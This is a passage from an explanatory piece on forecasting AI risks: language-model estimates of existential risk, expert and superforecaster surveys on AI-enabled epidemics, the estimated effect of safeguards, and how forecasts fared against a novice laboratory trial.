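Someone who calls every warning a false alarm can build up an impressive record in the same way.

A forecaster might also consult AI models, but their answers vary less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while those of 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' answers are probably similar largely because the models were trained on much of the same text, so 200 of them may amount to only a few independent opinions. The models also almost never gave malicious use as the main cause, so their 10% is not an estimate of the risk from AI misuse. In the SaferAI study of cyber-attacks, models role-playing as experts gave lower estimates of the harm AI would add than the human experts did, and with less uncertainty.

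### Forecasting biological risk

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. They estimated how each of a list of abilities that AI might gain would change the chance of people causing an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The estimates covered accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as well as attacks.

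| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The last two rows are particularly useful because they give a numerical forecast of how well prevention would work. The experts expected the safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

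Conditional forecasts also have to be consistent with each other. An expert who gives a 0.3% chance overall and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists can't think that AI is very likely to match them in time:

0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2, or 20% at most

Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An expert who took the conditional forecast literally would then have had to raise the estimate to 1.5%.

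A second survey suggests that people don't change their minds that much. In August 2025 Active Site asked the institute for forecasts of its laboratory trial with novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate of the epidemic risk in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because this was a different panel and its definition of an epidemic also included one that caused $1 trillion in damage. But members of the first panel may have exaggerated how much a good test score would worry them. They may also have imagined that an AI able to pass the test would be better at everything else.

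The second panel overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish the main tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40%, while superforecasters said 16%. The first panel had expected AI to take longer than it did to pass a written test. Someone forecasting misuse should therefore estimate AI's test performance separately from how much it helps novices in a laboratory.

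After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 9 raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That was a sensible response to one small trial of ageing models, but the new estimate is hard to check because, at that rate, such an epidemic would happen about once in 500 years. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls checking such estimates against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge.

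Forecasts about a repeat of the trial would be much easier to check. The panel expected about 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site ran the trial again in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Its median estimate of the epidemic risk would rise to 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded.
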